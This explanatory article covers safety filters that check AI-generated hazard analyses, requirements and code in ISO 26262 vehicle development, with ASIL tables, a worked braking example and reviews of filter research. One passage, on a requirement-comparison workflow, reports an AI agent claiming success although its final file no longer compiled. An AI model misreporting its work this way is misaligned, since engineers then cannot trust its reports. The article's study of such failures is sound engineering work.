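# Safety filters for AI outputs in ASIL-rated vehicle development

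## How vehicle development rates risk, and where AI outputs enter it

In vehicle development, a safety filter checks whether engineers may use the output of a generative AI model. If the output fails, the filter blocks it or sends it to an engineer. Such filters are useful to carmakers and suppliers because language models can now draft hazard analyses, requirements, code and tests, including those for brakes, steering and other systems whose failure can kill. The international standard ISO 26262 governs how companies develop these systems. It grades the risk of each dangerous malfunction with a letter, the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which determines how rigorous the work must be. The harm that a wrong AI output can do therefore depends on the development step at which it enters and the system's grade.

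### From hazard to code under ISO 26262

Functional safety in vehicles deals with malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the second edition of ISO 26262, adapts the general industrial standard IEC 61508 to series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It covers random hardware failures, such as a memory cell that fails in one car, and systematic failures, which come from mistakes in a specification, design or program. A language model's error in a requirement is systematic. If nobody catches it, every car of that model has it, and replacing a part does not remove it.

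Work starts with an item definition, which describes a system, such as electric power steering, and its boundaries. In the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), engineers list the ways the system can malfunction and combine each with driving situations. One hazardous event is the motor turning the wheel without driver input on a country road with oncoming traffic. The engineers rate this event and write a safety goal that the steering must not apply torque the driver did not request. A functional safety concept then turns the goal into requirements, such as detecting unrequested torque and switching the motor off within a set time. More detailed hardware and software requirements follow, then a software architecture, then the code of the individual units, then the tests.

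According to *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017), a safety goal takes the ASIL of its hazard, and every safety requirement that engineers derive from the goal inherits that ASIL. A judgement made in the HARA therefore determines how other people write and test code much later.

Engineers draw the process as a V. S&P Global describes requirements running down the left side, implementation at the base and validation up the right. Salay and colleagues, following Spanfelner and others, say the left side assumes that engineers can specify a component's behaviour fully and verify each refinement against its specification. This is useful for AI outputs because a reviewer can compare generated code with its requirement, and a generated requirement with its safety goal. The HARA is harder to check this way because it has only the item definition above it and rests largely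 on what engineers know about vehicles, roads and drivers.

Each of these steps produces one or more work products, which are the documents, models, code and test results that ISO 26262 requires from a project. In Part 3 of the standard, which covers the concept phase, the clauses on item definition, HARA and functional safety concept each open with the step's inputs and close with its work products. The work products of one step become inputs to the next, and assessors rely on them to judge whether a project has met the standard. When an engineer copies a hazard table from a chat with a language model into the project's HARA, the table becomes part of a work product, although the chat itself is not one.

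### Severity, exposure and controllability

Engineers give each hazardous event three ratings.

- Severity (S) expresses how badly the event could injure people, inside or outside the vehicle. S0 means no injuries, S1 light to moderate injuries, S2 severe injuries that the victim will probably survive, and S3 fatal injuries or injuries where survival is uncertain.
- Exposure (E) expresses how often the vehicle is in the situation that makes the malfunction dangerous. The scale runs from E0, practically inconceivable, to E4, high probability. Where engineers reckon by time, E4 means more than 10% of operating time, E3 between 1% and 10%, and E2 less than 1%.
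- Controllability (C) expresses whether the driver or other road users can still avoid the harm. C0 means that people can generally control the event. At C1 at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, at C2 at least 90%, and at C3 fewer than 90%.

Exposure rates how common the driving situation is, not how likely the fault is. A steering motor that almost never fails still gets E4 if the situation in which its failure would be dangerous is an everyday one.

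A zero on any scale means that the event needs no ASIL. For the remaining classes, the standard's table gives the result:

| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
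| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

QM (quality management) marks an event that needs no ISO 26262 safety measures. Adding the three class numbers gives the same ratings as the table. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. Of the 36 combinations, 18 give QM and only one gives ASIL D.

The steering event could cause a head-on collision at country-road speed, which can kill, so severity is S3. Many cars spend more than a tenth of their operating time on roads with oncoming traffic, so exposure is E4. If the wheel turns suddenly and with force, fewer than nine in ten drivers could hold the lane, so controllability is C3. The three numbers add up to 10, which gives the event a rating of ASIL D.

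Now suppose someone argues that 90% of drivers could hold the wheel. Controllability becomes C2, and the event drops to ASIL C. If the same person also counts only the minutes in which another car is approaching, exposure becomes E3 and the event drops to ASIL B. Both changes have a plausible reason, and neither looks like an error.

### What the rating changes

For a QM event, the company's ordinary quality management is enough. From ASIL A upwards, the standard adds its own requirements. For many tasks, it lists methods and marks each one as highly recommended, recommended, or without a recommendation for or against, depending on the ASIL. Salay and colleagues count 75 such software techniques in the first edition, 34 of them for individual software units.

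Recommendations for error handling in the software architecture grow stricter from ASIL A to ASIL D. At ASIL A, the first edition of ISO 26262 recommends graceful degradation, in which the system keeps a reduced function after a fault, and makes no recommendation on independent parallel redundancy, in which separate channels do the same job. At ASIL D it highly recommends both. For unit tests, the standard highly recommends executing every statement at ASIL A, and at ASIL D taking every branch and showing that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. ASIL D also calls for a functional safety assessment by people independent of the department that developed the system, while ASIL A requires no such assessment.

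A rating that is too low can therefore remove the second channel, the stricter tests and the outside assessor, all of which might have caught other mistakes. The standard also gives software tools a tool confidence level, which sets how much evidence a tool needs before engineers may rely on its output.

### Three standards with different scopes

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions. It does not cover nominal performance, which is how well a system does its job when nothing is broken. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction because the intended function is insufficient, as when a fault-free camera system misses a pedestrian against low sun. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers AI systems inside the vehicle, from their training data to measures during operation.

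Salay and colleagues call a component "programmed" if it is implemented in a programming language, whether a person or a code generator wrote it, as opposed to a component that is itself a trained model. By that definition, C code from a language model is a programmed component, and ISO 26262 applies to it as it does to handwritten code. A neural network that steers the car falls within the scope of ISO/PAS 8800. A runtime filter checks or replaces such a network's commands during driving, which is a different job from checking engineering documents.

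### How a language model produces its drafts

A large language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It predicts the next token from the text so far, adds it, and repeats until it reaches a length limit or an end marker (Petrovic, Zolfaghari and colleagues, 2025, *Survey of GenAI for Automotive Software Development*). Each prediction assigns a probability to every token the model knows. The software usually picks among them at random according to these probabilities, so the same prompt can give different outputs. If a model filling in the exposure class of the steering event gave "E4" a probability of 70% and "E3" 25%, about a quarter of identical requests would return E3, and therefore ASIL C instead of ASIL D. Developers can switch off the random selection, but small numerical differences between runs can still change the result when two tokens have similar probabilities,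 and one changed token alters everything after it. The model also doesn't check its predictions against the actual vehicle. Petrovic and colleagues warn of hallucinations, false content that often looks believable at first glance, and consider it almost impossible to use unverified results directly.

### Where AI outputs enter

A model can contribute at every step from hazard analysis to testing. In the hazard analysis, an engineer can give it the item definition and ask for malfunctions, driving situations, ratings with reasons, and safety goals. The model then produces a fluently written table in the same form as a human team's.

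Requirements are a natural target for AI because a single vehicle has hundreds of thousands of them, according to Petrovic and colleagues. In the work they review, models answer questions about requirement documents, extract requirements from diagrams and rewrite free text into a formal template. Confidentiality agreements often keep these documents inside the company, so developers tend to prefer smaller models they can run on their own machines.

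For architecture, an AI model can produce a system description that conforms to a metamodel, a set of rules on which elements may appear and how they may connect. Software can check that conformity before any code exists. This is one reason some teams generate code through an intermediate model, while others go straight from text to code. Petrovic and colleagues found both routes. One project asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo for C code that follows the MISRA coding rules, from free text or a formal specification. Another used small fine-tuned models and generated C via MATLAB Simulink, a graphical modelling tool. Newer models have since overtaken these, but teams still have to choose between the two routes.

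Models can also generate tests. TARGET uses GPT-4 to translate written traffic rules into a formal language, then builds driving scenarios from the result. LeGEND starts from accident reports and produces scenarios with a specific value for every parameter. A mistake in a generated test can let faulty code pass.

In the typical workflow that Petrovic and colleagues draw from this literature, generated code usually goes into a simulation first, and a human expert stays involved. When the industry alliance COVESA (2025) launched a generative AI project, it complained that requirements platforms, modelling tools, test systems and validation environments rarely let AI assistants work together.

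### How far adoption has gone

General Motors chief executive Mary Barra told investors on the company's earnings call of 28 April 2026 that "nearly 90% of the code written by our autonomy team is generated by AI", according to the machine-made transcript *$GM General Motors Q1 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026). Jalopnik's *Almost 90% Of GM's Next-Gen Super Cruise Code Is AI-Generated* (2026) reported that the team is building a version of the Super Cruise driving system that will let drivers take their eyes off the road and is due in 2028 on the Cadillac Escalade IQ.

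The number is hard to interpret because Barra's prepared remarks did not explain how GM counts the share, how much of the code will run in the car and how much serves simulation or internal tools, what ASIL it carries, or how engineers review it. A month earlier, GM's *Building the case for AV safety* (2026) described the company's use of safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based explanations of how a system can operate safely on public roads. That post describes simulation, closed-course tests and supervised road tests, but does not mention AI-generated code. Barra's statement is good evidence that a large carmaker uses AI to generate code at scale for a driving system, but it does not indicate the quality of that code.

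A survey by RunSafe Security found similar results for embedded software, the software inside devices. Help Net Security's *From experiment to production, AI settles into embedded software development* reports that more than 80% of respondents use AI for tasks such as coding, testing or documentation, and that 83% have put AI-generated code into production, at least in limited cases. The most common use was testing and validation (28%), ahead of code generation (19%). RunSafe has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells security products for embedded software. The respondents work across several industries, including energy and medical devices, and the article gives neither a sample size nor separate figures for carmakers. Almost all respondents (96%) were confident that their existing tools would find vulnerabilities in AI-generated code, but their confidence doesn't show how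 many faulty outputs those tools catch.

European industry is planning for much heavier use of AI. AI4SDV, a research project with more than 50 partners, including Mercedes-Benz Tech Innovation, Valeo and Infineon, is to build an open set of AI tools for vehicle software. The project has only just started. HLRS's *AI4SDV*, the project page of the Stuttgart computing centre, says it runs from 1 September 2026 to 31 October 2029. Its ambitions, according to an October announcement, idw's *Fraunhofer IESE Brings Safety Engineering to Trustworthy AI-Assisted Development of Software-Defined Vehicles* (2026), are AI support for up to 80% of engineering tasks in the long term and over 30% fewer errors in the first complete versions of functions.

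The Fraunhofer institute handles safety engineering in AI4SDV. Jan Reich, a department head there, sees little point in writing software much faster if the safety case then arrives months late. The institute is studying how AI can extract safety-relevant knowledge from standards and support safety analyses, and how engineers can review and correct the AI's output.

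## What a safety filter is and what a passed check means

A safety filter takes a model's output and the context in which engineers want to use it, and decides whether to accept, reject, or escalate the output. For a generated requirement, the context includes the item definition, the safety goal above the requirement, and the project's current list of components and signals. The same requirement can pass in one project and fail in another, for example if it uses a lidar signal and only one of the cars has lidar.

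An accepted output moves on to the next development step, where the reviews and tests of ISO 26262 still apply. A rejected output goes back to the model or is discarded. An escalated output goes to an engineer with the reason for the doubt. The filter can be a short script, a compiler, a second language model or several of these in a row. An engineering filter runs during development, before the output becomes part of a work product, so unlike a runtime filter in a moving car, it can take an hour or wait for a person.

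### Chatbot content filters screen for other harms

"Safety filter" also means software that stops chatbots from producing offensive or dangerous text. Microsoft sorts such content into four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and grades each as safe, low, medium or high. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, the default setting blocks prompts and answers graded medium or high. A requirement that lets a steering motor apply twice the safe torque fits none of the four categories, so it would pass.

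Hazard analyses also describe injuries and deaths, which a content filter may mistake for harmful text. Most of these descriptions should pass under Microsoft's definitions, which rate low-intensity mentions of death as only low severity, but the classifier can still make mistakes. Donoher (2025), in *Updates to content filtering?*, described asking GPT-4 to convert an incident report that mentioned injuries into structured data. The filter blocked the identical prompt about 60% of the time for suspected self-harm. Some weeks later the same prompt passed consistently, although Donoher had changed nothing. A forum moderator replied that Microsoft publishes no changelog for the classifier.

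This was one user's experience and did not involve cars, but an engineering filter that behaved this way would be hard to defend. Any test of its reliability applies only to the version engineers tested. *PGuard* (2026) reports that variants of its content filter blocked 3.69% to 5.05% of harmless text queries in real-world traffic. That traffic was general, so the rate for crash descriptions could be quite different.

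### Constraints on generation

A filter checks a finished output, whereas a constraint acts while the model is writing. The usual constraint is a schema, which lists the fields a record must have and the type of value each may hold. According to *ExtractBench* (2026), the large providers compile the schema into a grammar, and at each step their software removes every token that would break the grammar, so the model chooses only from the remaining tokens. OpenAI accordingly promises that the form of outputs from its Structured Outputs feature will follow the schema.

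*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) measured form and content separately for five small models on 14 tasks. Constrained decoding raised the share of outputs that matched the schema to 100% for every model, from between 78.6% and 100% depending on the model. Content also improved where the mistake had been one of form, such as a price written as text instead of a number. But on a task that called for a web search and an email, the smallest model produced only the search every time, and this output was valid because the schema required at least one action. Another model produced both actions, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

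Larger models show the same gap. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) had 21 models extract facts from documents and transcripts into a schema. GPT-5.4 ranked first overall. Its outputs matched the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values were exactly right. The benchmark gives "United States" a zero where the reference answer is "American", and the models ran with reasoning off or at its minimum, so the 20% error rate probably overstates how often such a model would mislead an engineer. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that for models whose tool calls were already well formed, adding a schema changed the share of correct calls by 0.0 percentage points.

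*ExtractBench* found that a constraint can even reduce accuracy when the schema is large and nested. It suggests that one likely reason is that an unconstrained model can skip a field it has trouble with or leave it empty. For a hazard table, it therefore makes sense to allow "unknown" as a value for exposure or controllability, and to have the filter escalate every record that contains it. Otherwise the model has to enter a rating even when it is guessing, and the guess looks the same in the table as a judgement.

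Instructions in the prompt are a weaker constraint. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) tells a model that drafts hazard analyses not to invent standards and to mark every standard it cites as needing verification. The marks show which citations to check, but a person, or a program with access to a list of real standards, still has to check them.

### Verification and validation

In ISO 26262, verification determines whether something meets its specified requirements. Safety validation provides evidence that the safety goals are adequate and that the vehicle achieves them. A filter can use verification methods, such as compiling generated code or running a test, but it decides only whether one output may go further. The project still has to verify the finished component and validate the vehicle. Cheng, Liao and colleagues (2026) note in *Workflow-Level Design Principles for Trustworthy GenAI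 in Automotive System Engineering* that final validation may still need vehicle tests and hardware-in-the-loop tests, in which a real control unit runs against a simulated car.

A program can check an output against what the customer or the safety engineer meant only as far as someone has written that intention down. *Validating Multi-Model AI-Generated Acceptance Criteria in Requirements Engineering* (2026) covers acceptance criteria, the conditions under which a requirement counts as fulfilled. Generated criteria can read fluently and still omit a constraint or rest on an assumption that nobody made. The paper concludes that people have to compare them with the intended requirement.

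### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Most checks in a filter test a necessary condition, a property that every correct output has. For example, every safety requirement needs a valid link to the goal or requirement above it, and every physical quantity needs a unit. An output that fails such a check is wrong, but one that passes may still be wrong.

Meeting a sufficient condition guarantees that the output is correct. Such conditions exist for small, fully defined tasks. For example, a program can take the severity, exposure and controllability ratings, look up the ASIL in the standard's table, and compare it with the one the model wrote. A match proves that the ASIL follows from the three ratings, but not that the ratings are right. If the model chose E3 for a situation that deserves E4, the ASIL can match the table and still be too low.

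Each added check can remove some faulty outputs that the others let through, but the checks are sufficient together only if no faulty output can pass them all. To show that, engineers would need a complete definition of a correct output, which they don't have for hazard analyses and most requirements.

Many useful checks sometimes flag correct outputs. For example, a filter might flag a requirement because it resembles nothing in the relevant standards, but an unusual requirement can be correct. Failing such a check is only a reason for suspicion, so the filter should escalate the output and let an engineer decide. A missing unit, by contrast, justifies immediate rejection.

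### A braking requirement that passes

The following example is invented. A project has a requirement, AEB-040, that a car with automatic emergency braking must stop from 50 km/h before it hits a stationary pedestrian on a dry road. An engineer asks a language model to derive the trigger condition, and the model writes:

> AEB-112 (ASIL B, parent AEB-040): If the time to collision with a detected pedestrian falls below 0.6 s, the emergency braking function shall request full braking.

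Time to collision is the distance to the pedestrian divided by the closing speed. The requirement has one condition, one action, a number with a unit and the word "shall". Its parent requirement exists and has the same ASIL. A reviewer who checks form and traceability will find no fault with it.

The number is wrong. At 50 km/h the car covers 13.9 metres per second. If the brakes need 0.2 s to build up pressure and then slow the car at 9 m/s², it travels 2.8 m during the delay and 10.7 m while braking, 13.5 m in all. At 13.9 m/s that distance corresponds to a time to collision of 0.97 s, so braking has to start about a second before impact. With a trigger at 0.6 s, the car has only 8.3 m left and hits the pedestrian at about 35 km/h.

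The filter could include a rule that repeats this calculation, and the rule would reject AEB-112. But an engineer has to think of the rule first and choose its assumptions. On a wet road with a deceleration of 5 m/s², the same formula gives 1.6 s. A trigger that early would make the car brake in many situations where the pedestrian was about to step aside, and drivers behind might not react in time. Under the stated assumptions, passing the rule would therefore be necessary for safety but not sufficient.

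### The steps of a filter

For requirements like AEB-112, a filter can work through these steps:

1. The model delivers a record in a fixed format. The trigger time, unit, action, parent and ASIL each have their own field, so later checks can compare values without having to interpret a sentence.
2. A schema check confirms that every field is present and has the right type. "0.6" written as text in a number field fails, and so does an ASIL of "E". The check is worth running even when the provider enforces the schema, since a length limit can cut a record short and someone may edit it afterwards.
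3. The filter looks up every reference in the project database. AEB-040 must exist in its current version, the pedestrian signal must exist under that name, and the ASIL must match the parent's. This step finds invented identifiers.
4. Domain rules test the content. One rule might limit trigger times to between 0.3 and 3 seconds, and AEB-112 would pass it. A rule that recalculates the braking distance would stop it.
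5. The filter combines the results. A failed strict condition leads to rejection, and a suspicious result sends the record to an engineer with the relevant evidence beside it.
6. The filter logs its decision with the record, the model and prompt, the versions of the rules and the database, the result of each check and the name of any engineer who overruled it.

Research prototypes have several of these steps. *QUARE* (2026), a system in which AI agents negotiate requirements, starts verification with fixed rules, such as requiring every operational goal to link to at least one higher-level goal. It then retrieves clauses from ISO 26262 and other standards, assesses whether the requirements satisfy them, and measures how many applicable clauses the whole set addresses. This last step is one of the few checks here that can reveal omissions.

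*ArgRE* (2026) gives a rule for escalating requirements to an engineer. The software converts each requirement into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and searches a collection of standards and technical references for the closest passage. If the similarity is below 0.60, the system flags the requirement as a possible hallucination and shows the engineer the closest passage and a confidence score. This can expose a requirement that sounds technical but has no basis in any document. It would help little with AEB-112, because a sentence with 0.6 s and the same sentence with 1.0 s have nearly the same embedding.

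How a filter handles a check that can't run matters as much as its rules. The database may be offline, the compiler may crash or a second model may fail to respond in time. If the program treats "no error reported" as a pass, the output will pass a check that never finished. The safer design starts with the decision set to "reject" and changes it to "accept" only after every mandatory check has run and returned a pass. With this design, a database outage stops work on all generated requirements, and engineers under deadline pressure will look for a way around the filter. The log should therefore also record each bypass.

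### Comparing requirement documents

Cheng works at the University of Oldenburg, and the other three team members work at the supplier DENSO. Their paper starts with a routine problem for suppliers, who must find every change that affects the design when a customer sends a new version of a specification, often hundreds of pages long. At first the team gave the whole job to one AI agent, which summarised each new section, found the matching old sections and listed the differences. The agent skipped instructions and hallucinated, and improving one part of the prompt caused problems elsewhere. Larger models reduced these problems but didn't eliminate them.

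Cheng and colleagues drew four design principles from this:

- Break the work into small activities and define the inputs and outputs of each.
- Use ordinary algorithms wherever they do the job, and don't wrap them in an AI agent.
- Strengthen the AI steps with methods from safety engineering, such as diverse models, voting and a return to an earlier checkpoint.
- Test AI outputs against necessary conditions for correctness, so that ordinary algorithms can filter out likely errors.

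The customers' documents are confidential, so the paper demonstrates the method on versions 3.1 and 4.0 of Automotive SPICE, a widely used model for assessing development processes in the car industry. Each version is about 150 pages long. Software splits both documents into sections and stores them. For each section of the new version, a language model writes a summary, finds the relevant old sections and lists the changes. In the search step, the model returns only the identifiers of the old sections and a normal program fetches the text, so the model cannot misquote it.

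Identifiers are also easy to combine. The team ran the search with three open models of similar size, Qwen3 32B, Nemotron 3 Nano 30B and gpt-oss 20B, and kept every section that at least one of them proposed. A majority vote would have dropped sections that only one model found. Together, the models found 79% of the relevant sections (a recall of 0.79), measured against a reference list that engineers had revised. Models may share blind spots, which is a separate problem for any scheme that relies on several of them.

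A union also collects wrong proposals, which the team removes with a text-similarity check called TF-IDF. The method gives each word a weight that rises with its frequency in a passage and falls with its frequency across the whole collection. Two passages are similar if they share heavily weighted words. A relevant old section should resemble the new section more than randomly chosen old sections do. The program draws several random sections and raises a warning if 30% or more of them resemble the new section more than the proposed one does.

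Removing the suspicious proposals raised precision, the share of proposed sections that are relevant, to 0.87. The paper reports "only a small recall drop" without giving a figure, so the final recall is somewhat below 0.79. Because the check only removes proposals, it can't recover a relevant section that all three models missed. Recall is the greater concern for a supplier that must not miss a change.

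For the list of changes, the model has to supply three things each time: a description of the change, a word-for-word excerpt from the old version and one from the new. If something is new or has disappeared, the model writes "not in v1" or "not in v2" in place of the missing excerpt. This structure makes several checks possible:

- If the model claims that content is new, its excerpt should have little in common with the old section. High similarity triggers a warning.
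- If the model claims that content has disappeared, the old excerpt should have little in common with the new section.
- A language classifier compares the description with the two excerpts and raises a warning if they contradict it.

These checks can also accept a false claim that a rule is new if the new version expresses an old rule in entirely different words, because the similarity is then low. The paper does not report how many wrong changes the checks catch.

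The second half of the workflow updates the architecture. The team models a simplified emergency braking system in SysML v2, a text language for describing systems that a compiler can process. The AI agent handles one changed requirement at a time and makes one small change to the model for it. The software then recompiles the model and runs additional checks, including one for multiple outputs driving the same input. If the model fails, engineers know which requirement change caused it. For tests, the workflow links each variable in a specification to a specific port, state or attribute in the model, so engineers can trace a test back to its requirement.

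In one failure, the agent's intermediate results compiled and the agent reported success, but gpt-oss 120B repeatedly replaced "::" with a full stop when writing the final file, which then no longer compiled. The checks on intermediate results missed the error because it arose in the last step. To remedy this, the team saves every version that passes. If the final file fails, the workflow returns to the last validated version and reports the failure. The engineer needs that report because the older version compiles but may lack the change they wanted.

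Cheng and colleagues say that errors remain. Their checks flag likely failures so that engineers can step in, and each company has to design and validate checks for its own application. Parts of the toolchain are already in industrial use, where they claim substantial time savings but give no numbers. They measured only the search for relevant sections. Those measurements are good evidence for dividing the work into checkable steps, but they don't show how many faulty requirements or architecture changes would get through the complete workflow.

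### Checking the order of events

Generated code can pass every coding-rule checker and still do things in the wrong order. In *LLM-Empowered Functional Safety and Security by Design in Automotive Systems*, Petrovic, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2026) use event chains to look for such mistakes. An event chain lists a function's steps in order. For example, the camera captures an image, the software detects a pedestrian and decides to brake, and the brakes act.

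In their workflow, a language model first extracts the signals that the code uses. A rule-based validator confirms that each signal exists in the vehicle's catalogues and has a permitted format and value. The catalogues cover the Vehicle Signal Specification (VSS), which gives signals standard names, and the messages on the CAN bus that connects the control units. The language model then turns the code into an event-chain diagram. Another program converts the diagram into structured data and tests it against rules such as "brake after pedestrian detected". If the event chain breaks a rule, the engineer corrects the code or asks the model to.

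The team tried this on three faulty versions of an emergency braking function. In one, the car accelerates when it detects a pedestrian. In another, it waits for a lidar detection although the car has only a camera. In the last, it brakes before it has detected anyone. GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B, which a company can run on its own computers, each had ten attempts per version. An attempt counted as a success if the event chain was correct and the rules exposed the fault. GPT-5 succeeded in 90%, 90% and 100% of attempts, and Llama in 70%, 80% and 80%.

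Newer models may do better, but the design has a weakness whichever model is used. The rule check is exact, but it examines an event chain produced by a language model. If the model omits or reorders a step, the program checks a chain that the code does not follow. Ten attempts is also a small sample, and nine successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 55% and 99%. All three versions contained a fault, so the experiment can't show how often the method would flag correct code.

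The tested rules cover the order of events but not their timing. A function that brakes at 0.6 s instead of 1.0 s still brakes after detecting the pedestrian, so code written from AEB-112 would pass.

### Missed defects and false alarms

A filter's recall and false-alarm rate have to be read together. If a model drafts 1,000 requirements and 50 are faulty, a filter with 96% recall flags 48 of the faulty ones. With a false-alarm rate of 20%, it also flags 190 of the 950 correct ones.

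| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty requirements | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Correct requirements | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 238 | 762 | 1,000 |

The filter catches 48 faulty requirements and misses two. It also raises 190 false alarms, so about 80% of its 238 alarms are false. The false-alarm rate is only 20% because it is measured as a share of all correct requirements, not of all alarms.

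The filter still helps considerably, since 5% of the requirements were faulty before filtering and only about 0.3% of the accepted ones are. If an engineer needs ten minutes per requirement, reviewing the flagged ones takes about 40 hours, compared with 167 hours for all 1,000. But this saves time only if nobody reviews the other 762 with the same care, and those include the two missed defects. Whether missing two is tolerable depends on how severe they are. An error in the text of a warning message is a nuisance, but the defect in AEB-112 could kill someone.

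The engineer's attention also affects how many faulty requirements get through. When four out of five alarms are false, people begin to expect the next one to be false too. If the engineer dismisses one in ten of the real alarms, about five more faulty requirements get through, more than the filter itself missed. An AI reviewer could sort the alarms first, but it would add its own errors.

When a better language model produces fewer faulty outputs and the filter stays the same, a smaller share of the filter's alarms are real. If only 10 of the 1,000 requirements are faulty, the filter catches nine or ten of them and raises 198 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in twenty is real. The share of real alarms is rp / (rp + a(1 − p)), where r is the recall, a the false-alarm rate and p the share of faulty outputs.

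Engineers can usually adjust the balance between false alarms and missed defects by moving a threshold. Suppose a more lenient setting lowers the false-alarm rate to 5% and the recall to 80%. The filter then raises about 48 false alarms and catches 40 defects, so nearly half the alarms are real, but ten faulty requirements get through instead of two. That may be a good trade-off for a QM function, but an ASIL D project would more likely keep the strict setting and accept the extra review time.

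Replacing indirect signs of an error with strict conditions can reduce false alarms without this sacrifice. A correctly programmed check for a missing unit or a nonexistent parent requirement never flags a correct requirement, so the 190 false alarms must come from similarity scores, rough limits and other indirect signs. If the project stores trigger time, speed and deceleration in separate fields, the filter can calculate whether the values are consistent instead of judging whether the sentence looks unusual.

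## The errors a filter has to catch

A checker can spot some errors from the output alone, but for others it needs a list of the car's signals, knowledge of how drivers react, or the requirements of the rest of the system. The table sorts errors by the information the checker needs. One output can contain several errors.

| Error | Vehicle example | What the checker must know | Check that can find it |
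|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed output | A row in a hazard table has no controllability rating | The required format | Schema check, parser or compiler |
| Invented signal, interface or standard | A requirement uses a lidar signal in a car without lidar | Which signals, interfaces and standards exist | Lookup in a catalogue |
| Wrong value in a correct form | A steering fault that few drivers could handle gets C1 | Physics, or how drivers behave | Recalculation if there is a formula, otherwise an expert |
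| Lost context | "On an icy bend" becomes "on a road" | The scenario the model received | Field-by-field comparison with the input |
| Missing hazard or requirement | The analysis covers brakes that act too late but not brakes that stay on | What a complete list would contain | Comparison with a grid of required combinations, or an expert's own search |
| Conflict with another part of the system | Two functions command the same motor in opposite directions | The other requirements and the architecture | Consistency rules, timing analysis or simulation |

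### Invented and confused signals

Software can easily find malformed outputs and invented names, and models produce both when they work with unfamiliar vehicle interfaces. In *Hallucination in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Pavel, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2025) asked ten models, all now old, to write a short Python program that switches the windscreen wipers off when the bonnet is open. The program had to read one signal from the VSS catalogue, Vehicle.Body.Hood.IsOpen, and set another, Vehicle.Body.Windshield.Front.Wiping.Mode. Three models ran online: GPT-4.1 from April 2025, GPT-4o from 2024, and Codex, which the paper dates to 2021. The other seven were small and ran locally, including StarCoder 1B and three versions of CodeLlama.

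The first prompt was a single sentence. The second added a list of 20 signals, and the third also supplied a code skeleton with gaps to fill. When a version failed, the team sent the errors from static analysis and execution back to the model and asked for a repair. The seven local models produced no sensible code, even with the most detailed prompt. For the three online models, the paper lists the error types in each version, which add up as follows:

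| Prompt | Versions | With syntax violations | With invalid references | With API conflicts | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 15 | 8 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| With signal list | 15 | 6 | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| With signal list and skeleton | 8 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |

An invalid reference is a use of something the program never defined, and an API conflict is a misuse of a library or a vehicle signal. With the third prompt, GPT-4.1 succeeded after one repair and GPT-4o after two. Codex eventually output that the task was unsolvable.

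When given only the sentence, all three online models invented vehicle signals, which a catalogue lookup would have caught. Giving them the signal list stopped this, but they then confused Wiping.Mode with Wiping.System.Mode. A lookup would not catch this error because both signals exist. To catch it, a checker has to know what each signal does, or run the program in a simulated car, open the bonnet and see whether the wipers stop. Other mistakes broke rules that a catalogue can store. One version tried to set a read-only signal, and another wrote a number to a signal that takes text.

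In three of the Codex versions, the wipers kept moving with the bonnet open. One scored 0.7 out of 1, and the two written with the code skeleton scored 0.9. The scoring rule deducts only 0.2 for compilation or runtime errors and 0.1 for a wrong or misused signal, so a program that doesn't do what it was written to do can still score well. A filter with a threshold of 0.8 would have accepted the two that scored 0.9. This wiper task shows that better prompts can remove the errors that are easy to detect and leave harder ones behind, but a single task can't show how often models make errors like the wiper fault in general.

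Invented standards are a similar problem. The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* searches hazard analyses for text patterns that suggest an unverified standard, a vague phrase or a missing statement of confidence. These patterns can catch "the system should be safe", which is too vague to test. Neither the patterns nor a list of existing standards can show whether a real standard applies to the system.

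### Wrong ratings and lost context

Most of a hazard analysis requires judgement and can't be looked up. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on this judgement with 3,000 hazard cases from industrial projects. Certified safety engineers produced the cases in workshops, and the researchers removed the names of vehicles, projects and suppliers. Two engineers then reviewed each case independently. They agreed on about 90% of the annotations, and a senior engineer settled the rest.

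Every case involves the same malfunction, in which the powertrain delivers drive force that nobody requested. The cases differ in manoeuvre, road layout, weather, visibility, speeds, distance and the other road users nearby. The benchmark uses 1,000 of them for testing and sets it up as two tasks:

- In the hazard analysis task, the model receives the scenario and describes the hazardous event, the hazard and the people at risk.
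- In the risk assessment task, it rates exposure, severity and controllability, from which the ASIL follows. It also writes a safety goal and estimates how long the car can tolerate the fault before a hazardous event may follow.

Each of the nine models was run with two prompts. Both contained three solved cases similar to the one being tested, and one also included an instruction to write out the reasoning before answering.

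For the hazard analysis, another language model, Qwen3.6-Max, scored the answers from 0 to 1 by comparing them with the engineers' texts. On a sample of 180 outputs, its scores correlated strongly with those of certified engineers. Sixteen of the 18 combinations of model and prompt scored above 0.93 for identifying the people at risk, but the best score for the causal chain from malfunction to hazardous event was 0.200. Wu and colleagues conclude that models generally perform well at generating hazardous events. The causal-chain scores do not support this conclusion, although the scores for people at risk do.

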